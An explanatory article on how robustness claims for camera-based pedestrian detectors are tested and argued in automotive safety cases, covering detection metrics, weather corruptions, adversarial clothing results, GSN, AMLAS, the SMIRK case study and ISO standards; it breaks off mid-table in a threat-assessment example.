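# Robustness claims for pedestrian detectors: weather, sensor noise and adversarial clothing

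## Pedestrian detectors, robustness tests and safety cases

A pedestrian detector is a computer program that finds people in camera images. Road vehicles use it for automatic emergency braking, which slows the vehicle when somebody is in its path, and self-driving cars use it alongside radar and laser scanners. Almost all current detectors are neural networks. Developers train them on thousands of street images in which annotators have drawn a box around every pedestrian, instead of writing rules for what a person looks like. A network can do well on images that resemble its training set and far worse on others. Engineers call it robust to a change in the images if it performs about as well after the change.

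To test robustness, developers either run the detector on images with real or simulated fog, rain, sensor noise or blur, or print a pattern computed to hide a person from the detector on a card or shirt. In both cases they count the pedestrians it still finds. The results can serve as evidence in a safety case, a manufacturer's structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Tests in bad weather can support limited claims about bad weather. Robustness to deliberate attack is much harder to argue from tests, and safety arguments have so far mostly left this claim unsupported.

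### Scoring a detector

The detector takes an image as input, usually one of a stream. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) work with a stereo camera above the rear-view mirror that delivers 30 images a second at 1280 by 960 pixels. For each image the detector returns a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network tends to propose several overlapping boxes for the same person, so a clean-up step discards most of the duplicates. The developer also picks a confidence threshold, and the program drops every box that scores below it.

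Testers compare the remaining boxes with the ones the annotators drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. By convention, a detection counts as a match if its IoU with a true box is above an overlap threshold of 0.5. If a true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a detected box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the detection is a match. If the detected box is 15 pixels off, the IoU is 2,500 over 5,500, or 0.45, and testers count two errors, a missed pedestrian (a false negative) and a false alarm (a false positive).

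The miss rate is the number of missed pedestrians divided by the number present. Testers divide false alarms by the number of images to get false positives per image (FPPI), because an image has no countable set of places where the detector correctly reported nobody, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) explains.

A small example shows how these numbers change. Suppose a test set has 10 images and 5 pedestrians, and the detector returns six boxes. Their confidence scores, from highest to lowest, are 0.95 (correct), 0.90 (correct), 0.80 (false alarm), 0.70 (correct), 0.40 (correct) and 0.30 (false alarm). No box matches the fifth pedestrian. Precision, in the last column, is the share of reported boxes that are correct.

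| Confidence threshold | Pedestrians found | False alarms | Miss rate | FPPI | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 of 5 | 0 | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 40% | 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.35 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 20% | 0.2 | 67% |

A detector's miss rate depends on its threshold, so a miss rate reported without the threshold is close to meaningless. For this reason, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how pose and occlusion affect detection, gives results at four thresholds between 0 and 0.75.

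Researchers who want a single number per detector use one of two summaries. The log-average miss rate, standard for pedestrian benchmarks, is the geometric mean of the detector's miss rates at nine FPPI limits evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. In the example, the four limits below 0.1 permit no false alarms, so the miss rate there is 60%. At the other five it is 20%, and the geometric mean is about 33%.

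Recall is the share of pedestrians found, or one minus the miss rate. Average precision (AP) summarises precision over all levels of recall. In its simplest form, the tester goes down the ranked list, notes the precision each time a new pedestrian is found, and scores zero for anyone never found. Here that gives 100%, 100%, 75%, 80% and 0%, which average to an AP of 71%. Benchmarks often smooth the precision-recall curve first, which would shift the figure slightly. "AP50" means AP at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

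Neither summary was designed for safety arguments. Both average over thresholds, whereas a detector in a car runs at one, and both weigh every pedestrian in the test set equally. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) point out that the most common benchmark subset, which filters people by pixel height and visibility, can leave out somebody standing directly in front of the car. They propose a separate score for clearly visible people within braking distance, which they put at 22 metres for a car travelling at 30 km/h. A person at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in the image. They reasonably argue that a miss there matters more than a miss in a distant crowd. Safety requirements tend to take this narrower form. For example, Borg and colleagues allow a miss rate of at most 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres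 of a car with a simulated emergency brake.

### Corruptions and attacks

A corruption is an image degradation that nobody designed to cause errors, such as fog, rain, darkness, sensor noise or blur. Researchers often simulate corruptions on clear images at different strengths, called severities and usually numbered 1 to 5. Others collect images in real bad weather.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes from one driving dataset, then tested them without adjustment on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another. For YOLO11m, the strongest of the five in clear weather, AP50 on pedestrians was 63.9% in clear conditions, 57.3% in fog, 57.5% in snow, 48.8% in rain and 41.8% at night. Its recall at the reported operating point fell from 55% in clear conditions to 36% at night.

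These numbers can't be compared directly with a requirement like the 7% above, because they cover pedestrians at all distances. The clear and bad-weather images also come from different datasets, so some of the drop may be due to different streets and cameras, and a manufacturer would normally include rain and darkness in the training set. The study does show that an average over object classes can easily hide a drop in pedestrian detection. YOLO11m's average score over all four classes (car, bus, truck, person) was slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, and the study records a fog loss of zero, even though the model's score on pedestrians fell by a tenth.

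An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a detector miss the object carrying it. Adversarial clothing extends the pattern over a whole garment so that it works from several viewing angles. The usual measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images in which the detector misses the person wearing the pattern.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed such a pattern on cloth, had it tailored into a shirt and trousers, and filmed two people turning in circles in them. They counted an attack as successful if no person box had both an overlap and a confidence above 0.5. The ASR against Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, was 96.06% without any defence. However, the test used only two people, both between 178 and 188 cm tall, and Faster R-CNN with general-purpose training is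 not a car maker's detector. A lower confidence threshold would probably not have detected the wearers, at least in the simulated version of the attack. On rendered images, the detector's AP on people was 88.52% with clothes in a random pattern and 0.03% with the computed pattern, and AP also takes in low-confidence boxes. A newer paper, *AdvTiles* (2026), describes camouflage clothing with a physical ASR above 90% at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

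Judging by the random-pattern result in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a tester who dressed people in a thousand random patterns would probably have passed this detector. Corruptions such as rain occur with some frequency, so a developer can find out how often it rains where the car will drive, sample accordingly, and estimate an average miss rate. An attacker instead searches for the one pattern on which the detector fails, and the average over all other patterns is almost no help in predicting the result for that one. The 96% is a rate among people who wear the clothes and does not measure how many people will wear them.

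### Safety cases and their notation

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. For road vehicles, that environment is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of road, weather, light and speed in which the system is meant to work. Gauerhof and colleagues, for example, assume British roads in daylight with variable weather. An ODD can exclude snow or night, provided that the vehicle has some way to avoid operating in them.

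Many industries draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body, maintains its definition, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out these elements:

- A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim.
- A strategy, a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that links a goal to the sub-goals beneath it.
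- A solution, a circle, is a reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context states or cites what a reader needs in order to interpret a claim, and limits its scope.
- An assumption, an oval with the letter A, is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" on which everything beneath it relies.
- An undeveloped goal has a hollow diamond at its lower edge. Its author has stated the claim and deliberately left the argument for it out.

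For a pedestrian detector, the top of such a diagram might read as follows.

- Goal 1: The detector finds pedestrians as required throughout the ODD.
  - Context: the written ODD, and a definition of "as required", for instance a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres.
  - Strategy: argument over the kinds of image that reach the detector.
  - Assumption: clear, corrupted and attacked images together make up every kind that matters.
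    - Goal 2: The detector finds pedestrians as required in clear conditions. Solution: results on a clear-weather test set.
    - Goal 3: The detector finds pedestrians as required under the corruptions that occur in the ODD. Solution: results of the corruption tests.
    - Goal 4: The detector finds pedestrians as required when they wear or carry patterns made to hide them. Undeveloped.

In GSN, sub-goals support their parent goal jointly, so the parent is established if all of them are true. Because Goal 4 is empty, Goal 1 is not fully supported, however good the weather tests are. The diagram is still not misleading, because readers can see the gap.

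An author can avoid the diamond by rewriting Goal 1 to cover only pedestrians without such patterns, replacing Goal 4 with an assumption that nobody in the ODD wears one, or referring the matter to a separate security argument. When evidence is missing, SCSC advises making the claim less specific or bounding it more carefully, then reviewing every higher claim that depended on it, because those may have become weaker too. Bounding the claim is straightforward for fog, because a car can often detect fog and hand control back to the driver. But a car whose detector misses someone wearing an adversarial shirt has no obvious way to detect that it has left its ODD.

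ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), is one of two documents that shape how automotive engineers fill in such a diagram. It covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate performance, such as poor perception, rather than by a failed part. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but, as Borg and colleagues note, explicitly excludes deliberate attacks.

AMLAS, the method of Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, covers only the machine-learning component. It starts from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle and has six stages: scoping the assurance work, setting safety requirements for the component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it on data not used in training, and deploying it in the vehicle. The process comprises 34 documents and other artefacts, lettered A to HH, including the system safety requirements (A),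 verification data (P), verification results (Z) and deployment argument (HH). At the end of each stage, the developer completes a GSN argument from a template, and may have to return to an earlier stage if the results are poor. The component's safety requirements must always include performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as the ability to perform well on inputs that are "different but similar" to the training data, and give flooded roads and sensor failure as examples. They say little about attacks, except that a security requirement should count as a safety requirement only if it influences the safety criticality of the model's output.

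### Three views and what divides them

That condition can be read narrowly or broadly, and opinions on adversarial patterns divide in roughly the same way. Some hold that testing can support robustness claims if each claim is bounded, meaning that it states the conditions, the population of pedestrians, the metric, the threshold and the confidence level. An example is the claim that in rain up to severity 3 the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, with 95% confidence. They consider Goal 3 answerable but have less to offer on Goal 4.

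Another view assigns Goal 4 to security engineering, which begins with a threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, wants and can change. The exclusion in ISO 21448 favours this division. Borg and colleagues follow it and therefore rank security among their lowest priorities. Others would keep Goal 4 in the safety case, marked with the diamond as an open claim. A pedestrian whom the car fails to detect is in the same danger whatever the cause, and if the safety case does not mention the gap, the people who approve the vehicle may never learn of it.

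Much of the disagreement is about facts. Bounded claims are practical only if they don't require too many test images, and tests on simulated fog, noise and blur are useful evidence only if they predict performance in real conditions. The urgency of Goal 4 depends on how well printed patches and clothes work outdoors, at driving distances, against detectors that the attacker has not studied. Whether the goal must stay open depends on defences and on certified robustness, meaning a proof that no attack within a stated threat model changes the result on a given image. A more basic question is whether a failed detection stops the vehicle from braking at all, since many vehicles also carry radar and the camera delivers another image a thirtieth of a second later.

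## The view that testing can support robustness claims within stated limits

Safety engineers who rely on testing seldom try to show that a detector is robust in general, since no finite test could show it. They start with a task the vehicle must perform, work out what the detector must do to support it, and list the conditions in which the detector must do so. A developer can then test this bounded claim by collecting images that match those conditions and counting the missed pedestrians.

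### From braking distance to frames

In a worked example, Gauerhof and colleagues from Bosch and the University of York start with the vehicle-level requirement that a self-driving car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They assume a top speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by about 20 km/h every second on a damp road, and conclude that it needs around 50 metres to stop. The detector must therefore have found everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it by the time the car is 50 metres away.

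The 50-metre figure doesn't quite follow from the assumed braking rate. A car that loses 20 km/h every second stops from 60 km/h in three seconds, and at an average of 30 km/h it covers 25 metres in that time. The figure would be right for a car that loses 10 km/h per second, or for one that brakes at the assumed rate after a delay of 1.5 seconds. Either would be a sensible assumption, so the figure is probably still usable. An outsider can find this error because the derivation is public, but couldn't check a manufacturer's statement that its detector "reliably recognises pedestrians".

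The detector must also miss a person in no more than one frame out of five and place people within 50 cm of their true position. Some misses are allowed because the on-board computer may not identify every object in every frame, and the component that receives the detections ignores changes that last for a single frame. At 30 images a second, five frames take a sixth of a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels just under 3 metres.

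Two more requirements cover robustness. Under RQ2, in their numbering, the detector must perform as required in every situation the car may encounter within its ODD. Under RQ3, it must also do so despite defined component failures, such as a camera lens scratched with age. "Every situation" is no easier to test than "robust", so Gauerhof and colleagues translate both requirements into requirements on the images. Under RQ9, the images must include a sufficient range of the weather and light in the ODD. Under RQ13, they must include examples of how the identified failures affect a picture. Engineers would find those failures through a failure mode and effects analysis, a systematic review of how each part can break and what follows. The weakness is that the argument depends on the quality of this list of image requirements, and somebody still has to judge what range is "sufficient".

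### What the images covered

Gauerhof and colleagues then trained a small neural network on JAAD, a public set of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe, and went through each of their requirements. The log-average miss rate for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels was 29.03%. The rate depended heavily on size, as these figures for people with nothing in front of them show.

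| Height in the image | All images | Images with snow |
|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 46.78% | 39.30% |
| 75–100 pixels | 20.22% | 13.78% |
| 100–200 pixels | 7.96% | 9.08% |
| 200–400 pixels | 7.47% | 4.44% |

Only the first two rows matter for the 50-metre requirement. Based on the pedestrian heights that Feifel and colleagues give, a person at 50 metres would be about 85 pixels tall. The cameras differ, but the requirement clearly concerns people who appear small in the image. Most people in JAAD were much closer than 50 metres, so the dataset also provides little evidence at that distance.

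In snow the network did better on small pedestrians and somewhat worse on those between 100 and 200 pixels. At best, this supports a claim about daylight streets with snow on the ground in a few places, not a claim that snow is harmless or helpful. No snow was falling in these videos, so the camera's view was clear, and dark coats may have stood out against the white street. The videos also came from only five locations, and most came from one of them, so the snowy images may differ from the others in more than the weather.

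Gauerhof and colleagues' data contained no fog, although fog was part of the operational design domain (ODD), and no images with a low sun. Lens wear could not count as tested because they had no images from worn cameras and no validated model for simulating the wear. They also lacked the processing pipeline needed to check the limit of one miss in five frames. They judged RQ13 unmet because the data included no samples of identified failures and nobody had tested the network with adversarial attacks. The second reason is a little surprising, since the wording of RQ13 covers only failures within the system. Attacks come up nowhere else in their assessment.

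A newer detector would probably have lower miss rates on the same videos, but it wouldn't fix the gaps in the data. Recent detectors still perform much worse in bad conditions, as the YOLO11m results showed.

Gauerhof and colleagues expected a public dataset to fall short, and supporters of the method can reasonably count the outcome in its favour. A developer can use the unmet requirements to decide what to film next, including British crossings, fog, people 50 metres away and people carrying umbrellas. The exercise doesn't establish that a detector could pass once the data included all of these.

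### A complete safety case for a simulated road

Borg and colleagues adapted most of these requirements for SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator, and completed a safety case for it. When the radar reports an object that the car will hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Simple rules then reject absurd results, such as flying pedestrians, before the car brakes.

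SMIRK's thresholds are more complete than those in the crossing example. Besides keeping to the 7% miss limit within 50 metres, the detector must find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. It may raise at most one false alarm per thousand images, and in 99% of five-image sequences it must miss a pedestrian no more than once. Four robustness requirements apply to pedestrians within 50 metres. SMIRK must perform as required in every situation within its ODD, and must identify people regardless of their upright pose, size and appearance.

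Gauerhof and colleagues derived the 50 metres from braking, but Borg and colleagues took the 93% from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it suited SMIRK. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of missed pedestrians. The limit of one miss in five images comes from a camera that delivers 30 images a second, but SMIRK processes only 10, so five images last half a second. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers almost 10 metres in that time.

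For the final test, engineers who had not worked on the model ran it on 208,884 simulated images showing three figures absent from its training data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. YOLOv5 alone missed only 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but it raised about two false alarms per thousand images, twice the limit. Adding the anomaly detector brought false alarms well below the limit but raised the miss rate within 50 metres to 3.2%. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false alarms and added 2,762 misses. Borg and colleagues accepted the extra misses because a driver can still brake for a person the system has missed, but can do hardly anything when the car brakes hard for no reason.

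Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their published figures don't fully support this. With the anomaly detector on, 2.3% of five-image sequences contained two or more misses. The written requirement allows 1%, while the results table uses a limit of 3%.

The average also conceals a failure to detect one figure, the road worker. In their analysis by group, Borg and colleagues concentrate on children, whom the detector missed most often, mainly at distances beyond the ODD. But 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were of the road worker, and the published counts imply that all of them occurred within 50 metres. Each figure appears in about a third of the images, so SMIRK must have missed him in 8% to 9% of his images taken within 50 metres. That is over the 7% limit, although the average is only 3.2%. The figures in the training data were two men and a woman in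 casual or business clothes, so the anomaly detector probably rejected him because of his clothing. A newer version of YOLO wouldn't help, since YOLO had found him. The fourth robustness requirement covers appearance, and SMIRK would have failed it if Borg and colleagues had applied the 7% limit to each group separately.

They also ran the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. The detector did not cause the other two collisions, in which the pedestrian started only 15 and 20 metres from the car and was hit despite immediate braking.

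### Narrowing the ODD

SMIRK's ODD covers only single-lane country roads between green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic, no dirt on the sensors and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues chose these conditions so that they could finish the safety case, which also leaves out attacks.

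Nearly everything that Gauerhof and colleagues could not provide evidence for lies outside this ODD, including fog, low sun and worn lenses. SMIRK has no counterpart to RQ3, the requirement on component failures. Borg and colleagues kept the data requirement on failure modes, but the scripts that generate their pedestrian images vary only the figure and its speed, direction and position, so the images include no camera faults. Borg and colleagues also strengthened the requirement on weather and light from a "sufficient" range to a "complete" one, which is easier to promise when the ODD covers only one kind of sunny day. SMIRK's case is therefore evidence that a developer can assemble a full argument for a detector, but not that the detector copes with bad weather.

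Limiting a robustness claim to a stated operational design domain (ODD) is honest, because anyone can read the ODD and see what it leaves out. A manufacturer might sensibly start with a small domain and extend it as evidence comes in, and Borg and colleagues suggest using SMIRK to study this kind of gradual extension. A small domain also keeps the work manageable, though they found that the safety case was large even for SMIRK's.

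However, the excluded conditions still occur on the road. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car will switch to a fail-safe or manual mode when it leaves its ODD, and that the vehicle-level safety case will cover the switch. This requires the car to detect that it has left, which SMIRK isn't built to do. Its anomaly detector originally analysed the whole image, and early results were promising for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. But whole images didn't work for distinguishing pedestrians from cones and pyramids, so Borg and colleagues restricted the check to the area around the detected person. The check also runs only after YOLOv5 has reported a pedestrian. If fog hides someone completely, YOLOv5 reports no pedestrian, the check doesn't run, and no other part of the system checks for fog.

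Excluding fog from the operational design domain (ODD) may be acceptable in a driver-assistance system, because the driver is supposed to be watching the road. A driverless car would need a separate claim, supported by test results, that it recognises fog in time and can stop safely. This will often be easier to support than a claim that it can find pedestrians in fog, and in those cases narrowing the ODD is a real improvement, although it replaces one claim with another.

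Narrowing the ODD also makes the system less useful. SMIRK's ODD excludes darkness and rain, the conditions that reduced YOLO11m's accuracy the most. A braking system that works only on sunny days can have an excellent safety case but prevent few accidents. A more ambitious developer would keep some bad weather in the ODD and would have to specify how much the system can handle.

### Letting human eyesight set the limit

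The limits are usually stated as severity levels, but these levels are settings in a simulation program, and an assessor can't tell from "fog up to severity 3" whether a driver could still see a pedestrian. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose deriving the limit from human perception. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect what people recognise in it, it should not affect the system's output either.

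To do this they need a measure of how much damage an image has suffered. They use a score called visual change, written Δv, which runs from 0 to 1:

Δv = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of how much of the original picture's visual information survives a change. Changes that people can't see or that improve the picture count as 0. This has an advantage over measuring change by simulator settings, because the same setting can have opposite effects. For example, extra brightness makes objects harder to see in a bright image but easier to see in a dark one.

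Hu and colleagues then recruited about 2,000 people online, showed them images for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each image contained a car. The study used eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise, with 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each kind and five answers per image. The researchers sorted the images by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals, which for frost was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a model must be at least as accurate on images with frost up to a Δv of 0.84 as it is on clean images.

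A second requirement, consistency, is that the model should give the same answer before and after the change. For frost, this applies up to a Δv of 0.91. Checking it doesn't require labelled images, so a manufacturer could run the test on large amounts of its own footage.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met either requirement with 95% confidence, for any of the changes, but this sounds worse than it is. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell by 0.45 percentage points under noise, from 99.53% to 99.08%. To pass with 95% confidence, the estimated loss plus a margin for sampling error must not exceed zero. The margin, which depends on the sample size, was about one percentage point here. ResNet50 would therefore have had to score about a point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which was impossible because its accuracy on clean images was already within half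 a point of 100%. A practical version of the requirement would have to permit a small loss, and whoever sets it would have to justify the size of that loss.

ImageNet-C, the benchmark that made five severity levels common, does not test frost, blur and noise up to the limit of what people can handle, so a classifier can do well on it and still fail on images that people find easy. Its brightness changes go beyond what people can handle. Rankings also changed with the test. On images with heavy JPEG compression, one classifier ranked second of seven on a comparable benchmark but last when Hu and colleagues checked whether its answers stayed the same.

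In a follow-up, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, covered 14 changes with 7,718 participants and 16 kinds of object. Instead of looking for one limit, they drew a curve of accuracy against Δv over the whole range, once for people and once for each model. They then computed a score:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the model's) / (area under the human curve)

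If people average 80% accuracy over the whole range and their lead over the model averages 12 percentage points, the score is 1 − 0.12/0.80 = 0.85. A score of 1 means the model is at least as good as people at every level. A few models were slightly better than people at particular levels, but none scored 1. The tests included the model that then led the ImageNet-C ranking, though newer models may have closed some of the gap. Shen and colleagues also found that several kinds of noise affect people in much the same way but affect models differently. A developer could therefore measure people on one of these kinds of noise and reuse the result, but would have to test the model on all of them.

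Applying this to a pedestrian detector would take more work. Both studies are about naming the object in a picture, which is much easier than finding a small figure in a street scene. Hu and colleagues also define requirements for detection, but leave the experiments and the use of the results in safety cases for later. The limits also don't transfer between kinds of image. For frost the limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on tiny, low-resolution ones, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and its own camera. That would need little viewing time, since 5,000 answers at 200 milliseconds each amount to 1,000 seconds. A harder problem is that Δv works only for changes such as noise, blur and contrast, and probably can't handle a raindrop on the windscreen that bends part of the picture.

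People who see a picture for a fifth of a second may also be the wrong comparison. A driver usually has longer and sees the pedestrian move, so the limits may be too lenient. In darkness, where people see badly, a rule based on human eyesight would allow misses that a car with better sensors could avoid.

Finally, the accuracy requirement is relative. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier satisfies it by getting a third of the images right both before and after a change. For a pedestrian detector, the human limit could define how much fog or noise the claim covers, but the claim would still need an absolute limit, such as SMIRK's 7%, to define good enough performance.

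### Safety cases since SMIRK

Published work since 2023 has changed the form of automotive safety cases more than the evidence behind their robustness claims. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a move from documents written by hand at the end of development to computer models of the argument that engineers extend as the vehicle develops. It also notes that some teams still use GSN to record decisions they have already made. This matters particularly for bounded claims, because an engineer who writes the claim after seeing the results can choose limits within which the detector passes, and a reader of the diagram cannot tell. Dating the requirements would help, as would keeping the final test images from the developers, which Borg and colleagues did.

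*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) extends the requirements-based argument to the whole automated vehicle and distinguishes the argument from the test reports it cites. The recent work most similar to SMIRK is *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025), which applies AMLAS and GSN to the object detector of an automated valet parking system. Its claims carry computed confidence values linked to evidence about the model and its operating conditions. If these values respond to current conditions, a vehicle could in principle become more cautious as the weather worsens, which a fixed ODD boundary doesn't allow.

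Few manufacturers publish their safety cases, so it is difficult to say how far they have gone. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and that legal discussions can halt such projects. They removed most of the information on which partner had contributed what.

Driving systems are also changing. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and produce driving actions. It still cites SMIRK, but such a model doesn't have to output boxes around pedestrians. Engineers might then have no miss rate to measure at 50 metres, and would have to test the original vehicle requirement directly by checking whether the car stops.

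## The view that deliberate attacks belong to security engineering

Some engineers would move Goal 4, the claim about people who wear patterns made to hide them, from the safety case to the manufacturer's security team. They start from how safety engineers deal with a hazard such as rain. Suppose it rains on 10% of trips, and the detector misses 4% of pedestrians in rain and 1% otherwise. If pedestrians are equally common on all trips, it misses 1.3% overall. The developer can lower that figure by training on more rainy images or by keeping the car parked in heavy rain.

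The process in ISO 21448 follows the same logic. As Borg and colleagues describe it, engineers judge whether a risk is acceptable, and if it isn't, they make the scenarios that cause it less likely, including those nobody has identified yet. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, also relies on numerical targets. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and probabilities for the AI component.

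Attacks have no equivalent of the 10%. The share of pedestrians in adversarial clothing is presumably close to zero today, but it could rise within weeks if a shop started selling the shirts. It depends on people's intentions and abilities, which test drives don't measure. An attacker can also compute a new pattern against an improved detector, whereas rain doesn't change in response.

Redundancy, a standard safety measure, is also less reliable against attackers. Two independent parts rarely fail by accident at the same moment, but an attacker may be able to make both fail at once. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, mention an example from elsewhere in the car. Lockstep microcontrollers run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results, and some are certified at the highest automotive safety level. Researchers have still made such chips fail by deliberately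 inducing faults.

Borg and colleagues leave attacks out of SMIRK's safety case because ISO 21448 excludes them. That exclusion is not evidence that attacks on SMIRK would be rare or difficult, and their paper contains no separate security analysis that the safety case could cite. Leaving attacks out is reasonable for a research system that runs only in a simulator, but a manufacturer that did the same would need a separate security analysis.

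### How the standards divide the work

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), excludes "cybersecurity threats" from its scope. It also excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. ISO has marked the standard for revision, so these exclusions may change.

ISO/PAS 8800 is less clear. Its scope, as stated in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unsafe behaviour due to "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components, and neither includes nor excludes attacks. Failing to detect a pedestrian in a patterned shirt looks like an output insufficiency, whatever the cause. But ISO leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level work under other standards, mainly ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448. If the engineers doing that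 work follow the scope of ISO 21448, they will not include adversarial clothing among the hazards they pass on to the AI team.

ISO's introduction to the specification also lists the related publications, but not the main vehicle security standard. Automotive IQ's trade article *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* nevertheless reports that the specification emphasises cybersecurity. The article mentions protecting algorithms and communication systems, so it is hard to tell whether adversarial clothing would count.

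That security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, requires manufacturers to carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) and recommends a cybersecurity case. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explains that this is an argument that a vehicle function is secure, much as a safety case is an argument that it is safe. Breier and Hou write that UN Regulation 155 makes a cybersecurity management system and a vehicle-level risk assessment legal conditions of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model.

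Regulation 155 is a strong point in favour of the security view because it doesn't let a manufacturer ignore attacks, whereas an author can leave a goal in a safety case undeveloped and still comply with the notation. However, the threats that Breier and Hou cite from the regulation's list are the extraction of cryptographic keys, debugging ports left over from development and manipulated hardware, which all involve attacks on the vehicle's own parts.

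Not every safety standard leaves attacks to security engineering. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) point out in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerability as a problem of neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims.

### Assessing the risk from a printed shirt

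A TARA under ISO/SAE 21434 has seven steps. For a camera-based emergency brake and a pedestrian in adversarial clothing, they might look like this.

1. **Asset.** Analysts list what needs protection and which property matters. Here the asset is the detector's list of pedestrians, and the property is integrity, meaning that nobody can corrupt the list. They also describe the possible damage, which is that the car hits a person for whom it would have braked.
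2. **Threat scenario.** A pedestrian's printed clothing makes the detector leave that pedestrian off the list.
3. **Impact.** Analysts rate the damage to road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), from negligible to severe. A collision with a pedestrian is severe for safety.
4. **Attack path.** Someone obtains or computes a pattern, prints it on cloth, and wears it in front of the car.
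5. **Attack feasibility.** Analysts rate how easy the path is, from very low to high.
6. **Risk value.** A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.
7. **Treatment.** The manufacturer avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk.

The fifth step, rating the feasibility of the attack, is the difficult one. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't prescribe how to do this, but an annex gives three example methods. The simplest is based only on the attack route. It rates feasibility as high for a network route, medium for an adjacent one, low for a local one and very low for a physical one. None of these describes a shirt captured by a camera 30 metres away. An analyst might choose "physical" because the shirt is a physical object, or "adjacent" because the wearer only has to be nearby. For severe impact, the example matrix gives a risk value of 2 for "physical" and probably 4 for "adjacent".

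Another method uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software weaknesses. It multiplies four factors, which cover the attack's route, its complexity, the privileges the attacker needs and whether a user must be involved. Breier and Hou show that an attack by a physical route can't score above 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. An analyst who labels the shirt "physical" therefore gets a very low rating, however easily the shirt fools the detector.

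The remaining method adds up points for five factors: the time needed, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, the window of opportunity and the equipment. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The illustrative ratings below assume that anyone can walk in front of a car at any time and that a computer and a textile printer are standard equipment, so the last two factors always score 0.

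| The wearer | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies a published pattern | up to a day (0) | layman (0) | public (0) | 0 | high | 5 |
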